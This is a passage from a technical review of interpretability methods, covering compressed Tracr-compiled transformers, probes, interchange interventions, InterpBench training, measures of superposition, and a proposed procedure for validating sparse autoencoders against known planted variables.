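Comparing layer outputs takes little compute, and it exposed the problem in `sort_unique`. But cosine similarity ignores vector length, which makes it almost useless for the `frac_prevs` model. In that model, the frozen first MLP layer can write only to `is_x`, and the frozen second attention layer can write only to `frac_prevs`. Two positive numbers in the same dimension always have a cosine similarity of 1, so cosine similarity would miss an output of 0.9 where the correct answer is 0.5. The squared difference used in the layer loss would catch this error. Neither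 measure shows whether a later layer uses what an earlier one wrote.

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a variable from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In the `frac_prevs` model, a probe for `is_x` would succeed before any layer had computed `is_x`, because `tokens:x` holds the same information.

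A probe's form determines whether it can detect a change of encoding. Suppose the stream encoded the count only in the magnitude of `target_pos`.

| Linear probe | Categorical encoding | Numerical encoding |
|---|---|---|
| regression that predicts the value | succeeds | succeeds |
| classifier that scores every value and picks the highest | succeeds | succeeds |
| separate yes-or-no classifier for each value | succeeds | fails for values in the middle |

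The classifier in the second row succeeds on a magnitude $t$ because it can give each value $k$ the score $kt - k^2/2$, which is highest at $k = t$. A yes-or-no classifier has only one threshold, so it can separate large magnitudes from small ones but can't separate 2 from both 1 and 3. A researcher who ran only the other probes would conclude that `target_pos` had survived compression intact.

### Interchange interventions

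An interchange intervention tests whether the model uses a variable. A researcher runs the model on a source input and saves the value of one variable, then runs the model on a base input and replaces that variable's value with the saved one. The researcher makes the same replacement in the program. If the model computes what the program computes, their outputs should still agree.

On the one-token input "x", the `frac_prevs` program sets `is_x` to 1 and outputs 1. On the input "a", `is_x` is 0. If that 0 replaces the value of `is_x` in the run on "x", the program's output changes to 0. The table gives the calculated outputs of three possible models.

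| Model | Answer on "x" | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x` and `tokens:x` in perpendicular directions | 1 | 0 |
| `is_x` and `tokens:x` in one shared direction | 1 | 0.62 |
| the second head gets its values from `tokens:x` alone | 1 | 1 |

The shared direction, with lengths of 1 for `tokens:x` and 0.618 for `is_x`, gives the right reading on every real input, so both compression losses can be zero. The swap shows that 62% of that reading comes directly from the token and only 38% from the MLP layer that is supposed to compute `is_x`. In general, if the two variables have directions $s$ and $t$, the reading left after the swap is $s \cdot t$. These directions overlap somewhat in the trained eight-dimensional model, so it should make this kind of error, but Lindner and colleagues don't report testing for it.

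The intervention shows that the token can affect the compressed model's answer by a route other than `is_x`, which is the only route in the original program. One can object that the swap creates a state that never occurs in normal use, in which the token is "x" but `is_x` is 0, and that the model makes no mistake on any real input.

Interchange interventions also have limits. The researcher learns nothing from a swap if the source and base inputs give the variable the same value, or if the variable doesn't affect the answer on those inputs. The results also depend on how much of the model is swapped. Replacing the entire output of the MLP layer in `sort_unique` transfers `target_pos` in whatever form the layer wrote it, so the test can't distinguish a categorical encoding from a numerical one. To check the labels that an autoencoder's score depends on, the researcher has to swap individual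 planted directions.

### Two programs with the same outputs

Compression may have unintentionally changed the algorithm in `sort_unique`. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) starts with two programs deliberately written to use different algorithms. Both check whether the previous token is "a" and the current token is "b". The direct program computes the previous token and then the answer. The decomposed program also computes two intermediate variables, one for whether the current token is "b" and one for whether the previous token is "a".

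The two models, compiled with Tracr, give the same outputs at all 98 positions of the 30 possible sequences of one to four tokens, so comparing their outputs on these inputs cannot distinguish them. They still need different answer keys, because the decomposed model's residual stream holds variables that the direct model never computes.

Lžičař then asked whether interventions could identify the directions the compiler had used. The two models had four intermediate computations in total, each with a pair of directions in the residual stream. Lžičař deleted each of these pairs and recorded how the outputs changed. The deletions changed 17.3% of output positions. Lžičař then measured how well varying the strengths of other pairs could account for this response on inputs held out from the fit. An error of 0 means the response is fully accounted for.

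| Candidate pair | Error on held-out inputs |
|---|---|
| the compiler's own pair | 0, up to rounding |
| pairs that belong to other named variables | at least 0.67 |
| best of 500 random pairs, by computation | 0.009 to 0.058 |

The compiler's pair was bound to do well, since deleting it defined the response, so the errors of the other pairs are more informative. Pairs with the wrong label failed clearly, but for one computation a random pair came within 1% of a perfect account. At the final output of each model, all 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's. When Lžičař let the two directions in a pair mix freely instead of varying them separately, the method no longer distinguished the compiler's pair in three of the four intermediate computations. So even in these uncompressed models, an intervention can support the compiler's labels without ruling out every alternative.

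### Training a network to match a known circuit

Linear compression leaves the compiled layers unchanged. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, object that this leaves the model too unrealistic, because it still contains components that are entirely zero. They instead discard the compiled weights and train a new transformer by gradient descent, using interchange interventions to make it follow the compiled model's circuit. The circuit is the set of attention heads and MLP layers that perform the computation, together with the connections between them.

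The new network has up to four attention heads per layer, while compiled models usually have one or two. The method assigns each head of the compiled model to a random head in the same layer of the new network, and each MLP to the MLP in the same layer. The unassigned components should not contribute to the task.

#### The three losses

Training draws pairs of inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. Write $M^H$ for the compiled model and $M^L$ for the network in training, and let $\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$ be the output of $M$ on $b$ when component $V$ takes its value from the run on $s$. There are three losses:

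$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} = \mathrm{loss}\big(y_b,\; M^L(b)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \mathrm{loss}\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V^H),\; \mathrm{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \mathrm{loss}\big(y_b,\; \mathrm{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, V^L)\big)$$

The behaviour loss trains the network to give the correct output $y_b$. The second loss trains it so that swapping the component $\Pi(V^H)$ has the same effect as swapping its assigned counterpart $V^H$, a randomly chosen component of the compiled model. Geiger and colleagues introduced these two losses as interchange intervention training (IIT). Gupta and colleagues added a third loss, which swaps a component $V^L$ that has no counterpart and penalizes any change in the output. They call the full method strict interchange intervention training (SIIT).

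The strictness loss tests nodes that plain IIT leaves untested. Suppose a network has to compute $3x + 2$ and only one of its three nodes has a counterpart in the circuit. That node could output $3x + 2$ while the other two output $x$ and $-x$, which cancel. The network would pass every test of plain IIT, because IIT never swaps the other two nodes. Swapping either one changes the answer, so the strictness loss detects them. Gupta and colleagues found that, in practice, components outside the circuit often affected the output of networks trained with plain IIT.

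They trained each of their main models until it passed all intervention tests on a validation set, which usually took one to eight hours on one graphics card. The resulting collection, InterpBench, has 86 models. Of these, 85 follow circuits from Tracr programs, and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers found in the language model GPT-2. The published tests of faithfulness and realism cover 16 of the Tracr models and, in part, the GPT-2 circuit.

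#### Tests of faithfulness

The networks behaved as intended when Gupta and colleagues swapped one component at a time. In 11 of the 16 Tracr tasks, swapping any circuit component changed the output every time. Swapping a component outside the circuit changed the output at most 9% of the time in the `frac_prevs` task and at most 4% in the other tasks. Replacing a component's activation with its average gave similar results.

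Other tests went less well. Setting a single component outside the circuit to zero sometimes had a large effect. In a task that compares the fractions of opening and closing tokens, zeroing the median outside component changed 75% of outputs. Replacing all outside components with their averages at once left accuracy between 63% and 100% on the 14 classification tasks, but accuracy fell to 52.5% on the opening-and-closing task and to zero on `frac_prevs`.

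The zero is partly due to a strict criterion, which counts an output as wrong if it moves by 0.05 or more. With a tolerance of 0.25, accuracy on `frac_prevs` is 84%. But the correct answers range only from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.25 is large.

Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many activations at once can push a network into states it never met in training, and that researchers widely regard setting components to zero as unreliable. The strictness loss also allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant, which is lost when the component is set to zero. They concede that the results may mean the circuits are "not entirely true". Replacing activations with their averages should preserve a constant contribution, so the failure on `frac_prevs` is harder to explain by a lost constant. Training swapped only one outside component at a time, so several of them together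 could still carry information about the answer.

#### Tests of realism

To test how realistic their networks were, Gupta and colleagues compared them with transformers they had trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. They compared the distribution of weights in the `frac_prevs` models. They also used ACDC, an algorithm that searches for a circuit by removing connections that seem not to matter. They removed the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and checked whether accuracy fell in the same pattern as in the ordinary model.

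| Model | Divergence of weights from ordinary model | Correlation of accuracy with ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |

On both measures, the trained networks are much closer to ordinary ones than the compiled models are. The strictness loss doesn't seem to help with this, since plain IIT scores slightly better, though Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to interpret. The SIIT models are still unrealistic in having very small gradients, possibly because they were trained to pass every test. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the small gradients put some gradient-based methods for finding circuits at a disadvantage.

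SIIT fixes which head or MLP layer computes a variable, but not the direction in which the network stores it. Unlike linear compression, it therefore provides no matrix $W$ whose columns a researcher could compare with a sparse autoencoder's decoder. The researcher can still check whether a latent's activations follow the variable's values. Gupta and colleagues did not test autoencoders, because their models have so few features, but they suggest training future models to match circuits in chosen subspaces instead of whole heads.

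#### Telling algorithms apart by their representations

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used the InterpBench technique to study how algorithms differ inside networks. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list first, and two detect duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks from each program, with different architectures and weights, all with at least 96% accuracy.

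They then measured how well a linear map could turn one network's internal activations into another's. From many comparisons they computed a score that is 1 if the networks of two programs are as similar as networks of the same program, and 0 if they are always less similar. Networks built from the same program scored high. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

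So representations can distinguish algorithms that outputs can't, even when the correct algorithm isn't known. A measure like this should also be sensitive to the kind of switch that Lindner and colleagues suspected, because a linear map can turn a categorical code into a number but not the reverse. However, the result assumes that SIIT preserved each program's algorithm in its 100 variants, and Sun and Toneva caution that a network can match a proposed algorithm in such tests without implementing it.

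### Several circuits in one network

Each InterpBench model does one small task, which puts little pressure on its components to serve several purposes. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024), Evan, a researcher in the MATS training programme, tried to produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, in a network whose circuits are known. Evan used SIIT to train several circuits into one transformer, with shared MLP layers but separate attention heads for each circuit. A token at the start of each input specifies the task.

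The four tasks were checking whether parentheses balance, checking whether opening parentheses outnumber closing ones, removing consecutive duplicates, and keeping only the first occurrence of each token. Random inputs are a poor test of the balancing task. Random strings of parentheses almost never balance, so a network can reach about 99% accuracy by always answering no, and swapping variables between two such strings rarely changes the correct answer. Evan therefore built a dataset with fixed shares of balanced strings and of strings that fail for different reasons.

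Evan also made two changes to the training method. Gupta and colleagues had updated the weights separately for each of the three losses. Evan added the losses together and got the training to converge by shortening the optimizer's memory of past gradients. The second change concerned how unused components were swapped. When only one was swapped at a time, two unused heads could learn the same task, and a later layer could discard the output of whichever one was inconsistent with the rest of the network. To prevent this, Evan swapped each unused component with a probability of 50%, so training often disturbed several at once. Gupta and colleagues later adopted both changes for the 69 models they added to InterpBench.

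Evan released the trained networks but ran out of time to check whether their neurons were polysemantic or to report sparse autoencoder results. The work therefore provides a way to build such benchmarks but no evidence that they contain superposition. Evan also reviewed the InterpBench tasks and concluded that some did not work as intended and others were pure memorization. The five tasks Evan judged most robust include `frac_prevs` and the opening-and-closing task, the two on which accuracy fell furthest when Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit.

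Evan raises a problem that applies to any benchmark of this kind. If an autoencoder trained on one of these networks doesn't find the expected features, the autoencoder may be at fault, or SIIT may not have produced the intended circuit. These explanations are easier to tell apart in a linearly compressed model, because the planted directions are known. Before training any autoencoder, a researcher can swap each planted variable and see whether the output changes as it does in the program. If it doesn't, the researcher can correct the answer key, such as by replacing the five values of `target_pos` with a single magnitude if interventions confirm the switch.

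## Whether compression produces more features than dimensions

A compressed model can represent every variable its program uses without having more variables than dimensions. A single linear map can then recover the variables from the residual stream without a sparse autoencoder. The proposed test needs a model with more variables than a linear map can recover, and the published evidence that compression produces such a model is weak.

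### Overlap and excess

The word "superposition" can refer to two claims about such a model. The first is that some planted directions are not perpendicular, so they overlap. The second is that the model has more features than dimensions.

An excess always brings overlap with it. If $n$ directions of length 1 share $d$ dimensions, and $n > d$, the cosine between at least one pair must have a size of at least

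$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}},$$

which is known as the Welch bound. For eight directions in six dimensions, this is 0.22. But overlap doesn't imply an excess. Two directions at 60 degrees in a plane overlap, yet there are as many dimensions as features, and a linear map recovers both features exactly.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and its applications, keep the two claims apart. Following earlier work by Prieto and colleagues, they count a set of features as superposed if each direction overlaps with another in the set and one decoder can read back every feature to within a chosen tolerance. They measure the quality of the reading by

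$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \hat f_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)},$$

where $f_i$ is the true value of feature $i$ and $\hat f_i$ is the decoder's estimate. A perfect reading gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. The pair at 60 degrees meets this definition, so the definition alone doesn't require an excess. For that, Shi and colleagues use the packing degree, which is the largest number of features that meet both conditions divided by the number of dimensions. A packing degree above 1 means an excess.

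The packing degree depends on the decoder. Suppose two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability 10% and otherwise 0, point in opposite directions along one dimension. A decoder with a ReLU is wrong only when both are active, which happens 1% of the time. Its $R^2$ is 0.89 for each feature, while the best linear decoder reaches only 0.5, however rare the features are. At a tolerance of 0.2, the packing degree is 2 with the ReLU decoder and 0 with the linear one.

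The attention heads in a compiled model read the residual stream linearly when they compute scores, while a sparse autoencoder's encoder has a ReLU. The autoencoder could therefore separate two features that a head cannot.

### From 14 dimensions to six

The compressed `frac_prevs` model works about as well with six dimensions as the original does with 14. The original never needed all 14, so this doesn't mean that six dimensions now hold 14 dimensions' worth of information. The table counts how many quantities in the original's residual stream can vary independently after the last layer, at every position except `bos`.

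| Reason for reducing the count | Quantities left |
|---|---|
| none (all coordinates) | 14 |
| `tokens:bos` and `tokens:pad` are always 0, and `one` is always 1 | 11 |
| the four letter dimensions always add up to 1 | 10 |
| the five position dimensions always add up to 1 | 9 |
| `is_x` repeats `tokens:x` | 8 |
| the program doesn't need to tell a, b and c apart | 6 |

Any linear method could reduce the 14 dimensions to eight, and then to six once someone knows which letters matter. Six dimensions are enough to give each independent quantity its own. Lindner and colleagues saw performance start to fall at about this size, below which there would be more independent quantities than dimensions. The match may be partly luck, because the count leaves out `bos` and the attention head's need for equal scores.

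Counting labels instead of independent quantities gives a different answer. The program relies on eight planted directions: `tokens:x`, `is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the five positions. If the six-dimensional model keeps all eight, it has more planted directions than dimensions, but two of the eight are redundant, since any four positions determine the fifth and `is_x` can be read from `tokens:x`. Whether the model keeps all eight is uncertain, because Lindner and colleagues published the details of $W^TW$ only for the eight-dimensional model.

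Categorical encoding creates this kind of redundancy in every program. When a variable with three possible values uses three directions 120 degrees apart, its readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Adding 0.5 to each and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 0 and 0, so a linear map with a constant recovers all three values. The packing degree is 1.5, although the variable has only two independent quantities and fills two dimensions.

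A stricter test compares $d$ with the rank of the covariance matrix of the variables the model keeps, which is the number of independent quantities among them. If $d$ is smaller than this rank, no linear map can recover all the variables, and recovering them requires a further assumption, such as sparsity. By this standard, compressing from 14 dimensions to six doesn't establish that the model has more features than dimensions.

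### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues developed a measure of superposition for networks whose features nobody knows in advance, and they applied it to compressed compiled models. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and add up the activation $z_{i,s}$ of each latent $i$ over all samples $s$. Dividing by the total for all latents gives the latent's share:

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j \sum_s |z_{j,s}|}.$$

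They then compute the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is higher the more evenly the latents share the activation. Its exponential is the number of effective features $F$, and dividing $F$ by the number of neurons $N$ gives the measure of superposition $\psi$:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad F = e^{H}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}.$$

For a compressed compiled model, $N$ is the number of residual dimensions. If four latents have equal shares, $F$ is 4. Unequal shares lower $F$, as in this example.

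| Latent | Total activation | Share $p$ | $-p \ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Sum | 100 | 1 | 1.280 |

Here $F = e^{1.280} \approx 3.6$, so $\psi$ is 1.2 in a layer with three neurons and 0.9 in a layer with four. Bereska and colleagues would count only the first as superposition.

They describe $F$ as the minimum number of neurons that can carry the features without interference. The `frac_prevs` model shows that this can't be literally true. Suppose an ideal autoencoder gave every coordinate of the uncompressed model its own latent, and the inputs were random strings of five letters. Leaving out `bos`, twelve coordinates are active at some point. The constant `one` has a share of 0.29, each position has 0.057, and each of the other six has 0.071, which gives $F \approx 10.0$. But the stream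 varies in only eight independent ways, so eight numbers and a constant are enough to reconstruct it. Entropy treats latents as separate messages and doesn't account for one latent being predictable from others.

#### Validation on toy models

To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models of the kind Elhage and colleagues introduced. Each model compressed 20 features into five neurons, with sparsity ranging from 0.001 to 0.999 and each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. They calculated reference values for superposition from the models' weights, then trained autoencoders with 40 latents on 10,000 activation samples from each model and measured superposition again from the latents alone.

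The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94. A simpler measure, based on the sum of the squared weights, also worked on the toy models but failed on the autoencoders, where it gave values of 0.1 to 0.7 instead of the expected 1 to 4.

A high correlation shows that the measure ranks models correctly, but not that its values are on the right scale, since the correlation would be the same if every value were 20% too low. Such an error wouldn't affect a comparison between two networks, but it could affect whether $\psi$ exceeds 1. The toy models' features were also independent of one another, unlike the variables of a compiled program.

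### Reversal and sorting

Bereska and colleagues' reversal and sorting programs both used a vocabulary of five numbers and sequences of up to five numbers. They compressed the models to various sizes and also trained ordinary transformers with matching architectures from scratch. For the compressed models that still had perfect accuracy, they trained autoencoders with 100 latents on the residual stream after the final layer.

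Both the compiled and the ordinary transformers settled at about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. The compiled reversal model has 45 dimensions, so most of them are redundant. As its size decreased from 45, $\psi$, the ratio of effective features to dimensions, rose from about 0.3 to about 1. It rose mainly because the model lost spare dimensions, although Bereska and colleagues describe the rise as increasing superposition. The number of effective features hardly changed, going from about 13.5 (0.3 times 45) to about 12.

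After $\psi$ reached 1, further compression didn't raise it. The number of effective features fell in proportion to the number of dimensions, and eventually the model stopped working. The same happened with sorting. By this measure, neither program produced more features than dimensions at any size.

Bereska and colleagues had hoped to test their measure on these models at many levels of superposition. Instead, they took the result as indirect evidence that the measure detects a real limit on capacity. The models' failure below this limit does provide some support that doesn't depend on the autoencoder. That support would be stronger if they had also calculated $F$ from the program's labels, which is possible only because the models are compiled, but they report no such comparison.

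#### Are the inputs too dense?

They suggest that these tasks resist superposition because their features are not sparse. Reversing or sorting a sequence requires consistent activity at every position.

Lindner and colleagues attributed the overlap between position directions in `frac_prevs` to the sparsity of the positions. At eight dimensions, each of the eight directions that the program relies on could have had its own dimension, so the overlap isn't evidence that the model has more features than dimensions. If the model also kept `one` and `tokens:bos`, it would have ten directions, and some would have to overlap.

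Distinguishing variables from their values makes the two explanations easier to reconcile. A position variable with five equally common values is active at every token, but each value is inactive 80% of the time. Elhage and colleagues' toy model already stored four features in two dimensions at that sparsity. Two values of the same variable are also never active together, whereas among five independent features that are each active 20% of the time, two or more are active on 26% of inputs. However, a program with six categorical variables has six active values at every token, so it never produces the inputs with a single active feature that dominate the toy model's loss at high sparsity.

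The models that Bereska and colleagues built could still have more features than dimensions, because their compression passes each reading through a ReLU, which removes negative interference. For example, a variable with five values can have four of them in two opposite pairs along perpendicular axes and the fifth on a third axis. Only one value is active at a time, so each inactive value reads as 0 or −1, and the ReLU outputs 0 in both cases. If each variable has its own three dimensions, the layers receive exactly the values that Tracr intended. An autoencoder with a latent for each of the five equally common values would give $\psi = 5/3$.

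So dense activity alone can't explain why $\psi$ stopped at 1, at least for categorical variables. Training may have failed to find arrangements with more features than dimensions, particularly since it ended as soon as accuracy reached 100%. The autoencoders may also have missed some values. Frozen layers can't be the whole explanation, because the transformers trained from scratch had the same counts. In Lindner and colleagues' version, which has no added ReLU, the opposite pairs would send negative readings into the attention scores, so fitting more features than dimensions should be harder.

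#### How autoencoder settings affect the count

The number of effective features also depends on how the autoencoder divides the activations. If the largest latent in the table above split into two latents with shares of 0.2 each, $F$ would rise from 3.6 to 4.7. For a layer with four neurons, this would raise $\psi$ from 0.9 to 1.2, although the layer itself would be unchanged.

Bereska and colleagues tested how the feature count depends on dictionary size in networks with 64 hidden neurons that computed parities (whether a group of bits contains an odd number of ones). They varied the autoencoder's dictionary from half to 16 times the layer's width. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a coefficient of 0.01, it kept growing, which they attribute to the autoencoder splitting single features into several latents. With a coefficient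 of 10, the penalty suppressed features altogether.

The Tracr experiments used a coefficient of 0.1, at the lower edge of the stable range. The dictionary always had 100 latents, about twice the width of the 45-dimensional model but more than eight times that of a 12-dimensional one. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks only under identical settings. They make a partial exception for the compiled models because they think the consistent boundary at $F = N$ may give the absolute counts some meaning.

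Even a correct total would not show which features the autoencoder had found, because the calculation uses only the sizes of the activations and never compares a latent's direction with a column of $W$. Twelve effective features could be twelve planted variables, or twelve latents that each stand for a combination of variables.

### The compressed computation model

A small network that isn't compiled shows that apparent superposition can come from how an experiment is set up. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced it as a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into components. The network has 100 input features, a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions and an MLP layer with 50 neurons. For each feature $x_i$, it has to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. The residual connection can supply $x_i$, which leaves 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLUs.

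Elhage and colleagues believed that networks could compute with features in superposition as well as store them that way. This model seemed to compute in superposition. A network that computes 50 of the 100 ReLUs exactly and ignores the rest has an average squared error of 0.0833 per feature, adjusted for how often features are active. The trained network had a lower error and handled all 100 features about equally well. However, the paper that introduced the model suggested that this "compressed computation" might not be computation in superposition.

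Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The network embeds its inputs along 100 fixed random directions, which form the rows of a matrix $W_E$, and reads them back along the same directions. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with typical overlaps of about 0.03, but not exactly so. The residual connection therefore returns each feature with small amounts of the others mixed in, and the MLP layer has to correct for this. Its actual target is

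$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E W_E^T.$$

The mixing term $Mx$ was an unintended part of the task. When Bhagat and colleagues trained the layer with $M = 0$, it no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. With random mixing matrices, the layer's advantage grew with the size of the matrix entries until their standard deviation reached about 0.03.

Mixing might only have helped training find a good solution that would then work without it. To check this, Bhagat and colleagues continued training a layer on the clean task after it had been trained with mixing. Its error immediately returned to the level of the simple solution. The neurons had also concentrated on about 50 directions determined by $M$. A solution built from $M$ alone reproduced the general pattern of errors but not the full advantage, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

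#### Changing the loss

The same task can produce what looks like real computation in superposition with a different loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing term. Trained on the usual squared error, the network still computed half the ReLUs and ignored the others. Trained on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

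The exponent applied to the errors can determine whether a network does better by dropping a feature or keeping it. Suppose a network can either compute one of two features perfectly and miss the other by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The total squared error is 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so squared error favours dropping a feature. With fourth powers the totals are 1 and 0.82, which favours keeping both.

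In the trained network, each feature activates a group of five to seven neurons, and each neuron is activated by 10 to 12 features. To test whether these groups identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons, for every pair with groups of equal size. The network's largest output was always for the feature whose neurons received the values. The simple solution's loss was about 28 times as high as the trained network's.

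Compressing a compiled model can't produce this kind of computation, because it shrinks only the residual stream. The model might store its variables in superposition, but it still computes each function with the neurons Tracr assigned to it. The lesson about the loss may still apply to storage. Lindner and colleagues and Bereska and colleagues both penalized the squared error of the layer outputs, which can stay low despite a large error on one variable if the others are accurate. Penalizing the fourth power might lead the compression to keep more variables when $d$ is small. Comparing $d$ with the rank of the surviving variables would then show whether the model stores more features than it has dimensions, without using an autoencoder to count them.

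## Testing sparse autoencoders on compressed compiled models

No published study appears to have matched a sparse autoencoder's latents one by one to the planted variables of a compressed compiled model, although Lindner and colleagues suggested this line of work in 2023. A Google DeepMind team tried something similar in 2024 but gave up because of problems with the compression. Lewis Smith described the attempt under the heading "SAEs on Tracr and Toy Models" in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024). The same update describes a way to test an autoencoder's dictionary separately from its encoder, which would be especially useful on a compiled model.

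### The procedure

The full test has seven steps.

1. Compile a program and list its variables, with the dimensions that Tracr assigns to each.
2. Compress the model to several sizes, using several random seeds for each, and keep every matrix $W$.
3. Swap each planted variable between runs to check that the compression is faithful. Correct the list if the model has changed an encoding, then compare $d$ with the rank of the remaining variables.
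4. Record the residual stream after every layer. Label each vector with its layer, its position and the true value of every variable.
5. Train autoencoders of several widths and sparsities, again with several seeds.
6. Match the columns of the decoder to the columns of $W$, after scaling both to length 1. Leave out any column of $W$ that compression has shrunk almost to zero.
7. Change the matched latents during a run and check whether the model's output changes as the program's does.

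The labels in step 4 matter because the right answer differs from layer to layer. The table shows how the eight planted directions used by `frac_prevs` behave on random strings of five letters, excluding `bos`. The compressed model is assumed to keep only these eight directions and compute everything exactly.

| Stage | Directions that can be active | Average number active | Different vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
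| after the embedding | `tokens:x`, five positions | 1.25 | 10 |
| after the first MLP layer | the same and `is_x` | 1.5 | 10 |
| after the second attention layer | the same and `frac_prevs` | 2.04 | 30 |

An autoencoder trained on the embedding can't find `is_x`, because the model hasn't computed it yet, so its absence there is not a failure. At the first letter, `frac_prevs` is a fraction over a single token and always equals `is_x`, so activations from that position can't be used to tell which of the two a latent represents.

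The third column gives the L0 of an autoencoder that uses exactly the planted directions. This number is unknown for a language model. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that training at an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. One of its tests trained autoencoders with five seeds at a range of L0 values on a toy model with 50 features in 40 dimensions. A compiled model would allow the same test on variables that a network computes. Even the correct average L0 may not be enough, because the number of active directions after the last layer varies from one to four. A TopK autoencoder with $k = 2$ has to leave out two directions when four are active.

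The last column shows a problem with testing on small programs. A dictionary with 30 latents could store each of the 30 vectors whole, without separating any variables. Testing on held-out inputs wouldn't expose this, because the same vectors would occur in the training data. The test therefore needs larger programs than `frac_prevs`, and some dictionaries should have no more latents than there are planted directions.

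For step 7, let $v$ be the decoder column of the matched latent, and let $f_{\text{base}}$ and $f_{\text{source}}$ be its activations on two inputs. The researcher replaces the stream $z$ in the base run with

$$z' = z + (f_{\text{source}} - f_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

This changes the contribution of one latent and leaves the rest of the stream as it was, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

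A latent can pass this test while representing more than one variable. Suppose `tokens:x` and `is_x` share one direction, with lengths of 1 and 0.618, as in the arrangement that gives correct readings on every real input. After the first MLP layer, a latent along this direction has an activation of 1.618 at an "x" and 0 at an "a". Swapping its activation between these two inputs changes the answer from 1 to 0, exactly as swapping `is_x` does in the program. But the latent represents both variables, and its direction matches both columns of $W$ perfectly. A one-to-one match would leave one of these columns unmatched.

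### Controls

The result for a compressed model is hard to interpret without several comparisons. One is to train the same autoencoder on the uncompressed model, where the planted directions are perpendicular, so superposition can't explain a failure. The variables still depend on one another, and an autoencoder might merge `is_x` with `tokens:x` because they occur together. Rotating the uncompressed model would show whether the autoencoder benefits from variables that lie along the coordinate axes.

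A random dictionary shows how good a match can be by chance, which depends heavily on the number of dimensions. The best of 100 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.86 with a given planted direction in six dimensions, and about 0.78 in eight. In 256 dimensions, the best of 8,192 random directions reaches only about 0.23. A similarity of 0.8 would therefore be far above chance in a language model but below chance in a six-dimensional `frac_prevs` model with 100 latents.

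Comparing the autoencoder with PCA on the compressed activations tests whether sparsity helps recover the variables. PCA returns at most $d$ directions, all perpendicular, so it can't recover more variables than there are dimensions. It may fail even when there are enough dimensions. If three equally common values of one variable point in directions 120 degrees apart, the data vary equally along every line in the plane, so PCA's choice of axes is arbitrary. An autoencoder with three latents can give each value its own latent.

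In the last control, the researcher sets the decoder to the true dictionary, the columns of $W$, and trains only the encoder. This shows how well the autoencoder could do if it had learned every direction correctly. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) uses a related control on synthetic data, where an autoencoder trained to reproduce the true features serves as a ceiling for those trained on activations alone. That supervised autoencoder still has to learn its decoder, which is already known from the compression when the control is run on a compiled model.

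Even the true dictionary doesn't guarantee the right coefficients. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that with a fixed dictionary, several sparse sets of coefficients can represent the same activation equally well. For instance, if `tokens:x` and `is_x` share a direction, no method can tell from one vector how much of its length comes from each. The true-dictionary control measures how often this ambiguity arises, so that the researcher doesn't attribute it to training.

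### Testing the dictionary and the encoder separately

A sparse autoencoder must learn a dictionary and find a few coefficients that rebuild each activation from it. Smith calls the first problem sparse coding and the second sparse approximation. In another part of the Google DeepMind update, he studies them separately using inference-time optimisation, which keeps a trained autoencoder's decoder, discards its encoder and computes new coefficients for each activation.

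Finding the best coefficients exactly is intractable for large dictionaries, so Smith uses an approximate algorithm called gradient pursuit, which Blumensath and Davies published in 2008. All coefficients start at zero. Each step then does the following:

- It subtracts the current reconstruction from the activation to get the residual, which is the part still unexplained.
- It selects the dictionary direction with the largest inner product with the residual.
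- It adjusts the coefficients of all the directions selected so far along the gradient of the squared error, by the amount that reduces the error most, and sets any negative coefficients to zero.

Plain matching pursuit never corrects a coefficient after setting it, which causes errors when directions overlap. Orthogonal matching pursuit recalculates all the selected coefficients exactly at each step. Gradient pursuit approximates this recalculation with matrix multiplications, which run efficiently on graphics cards.

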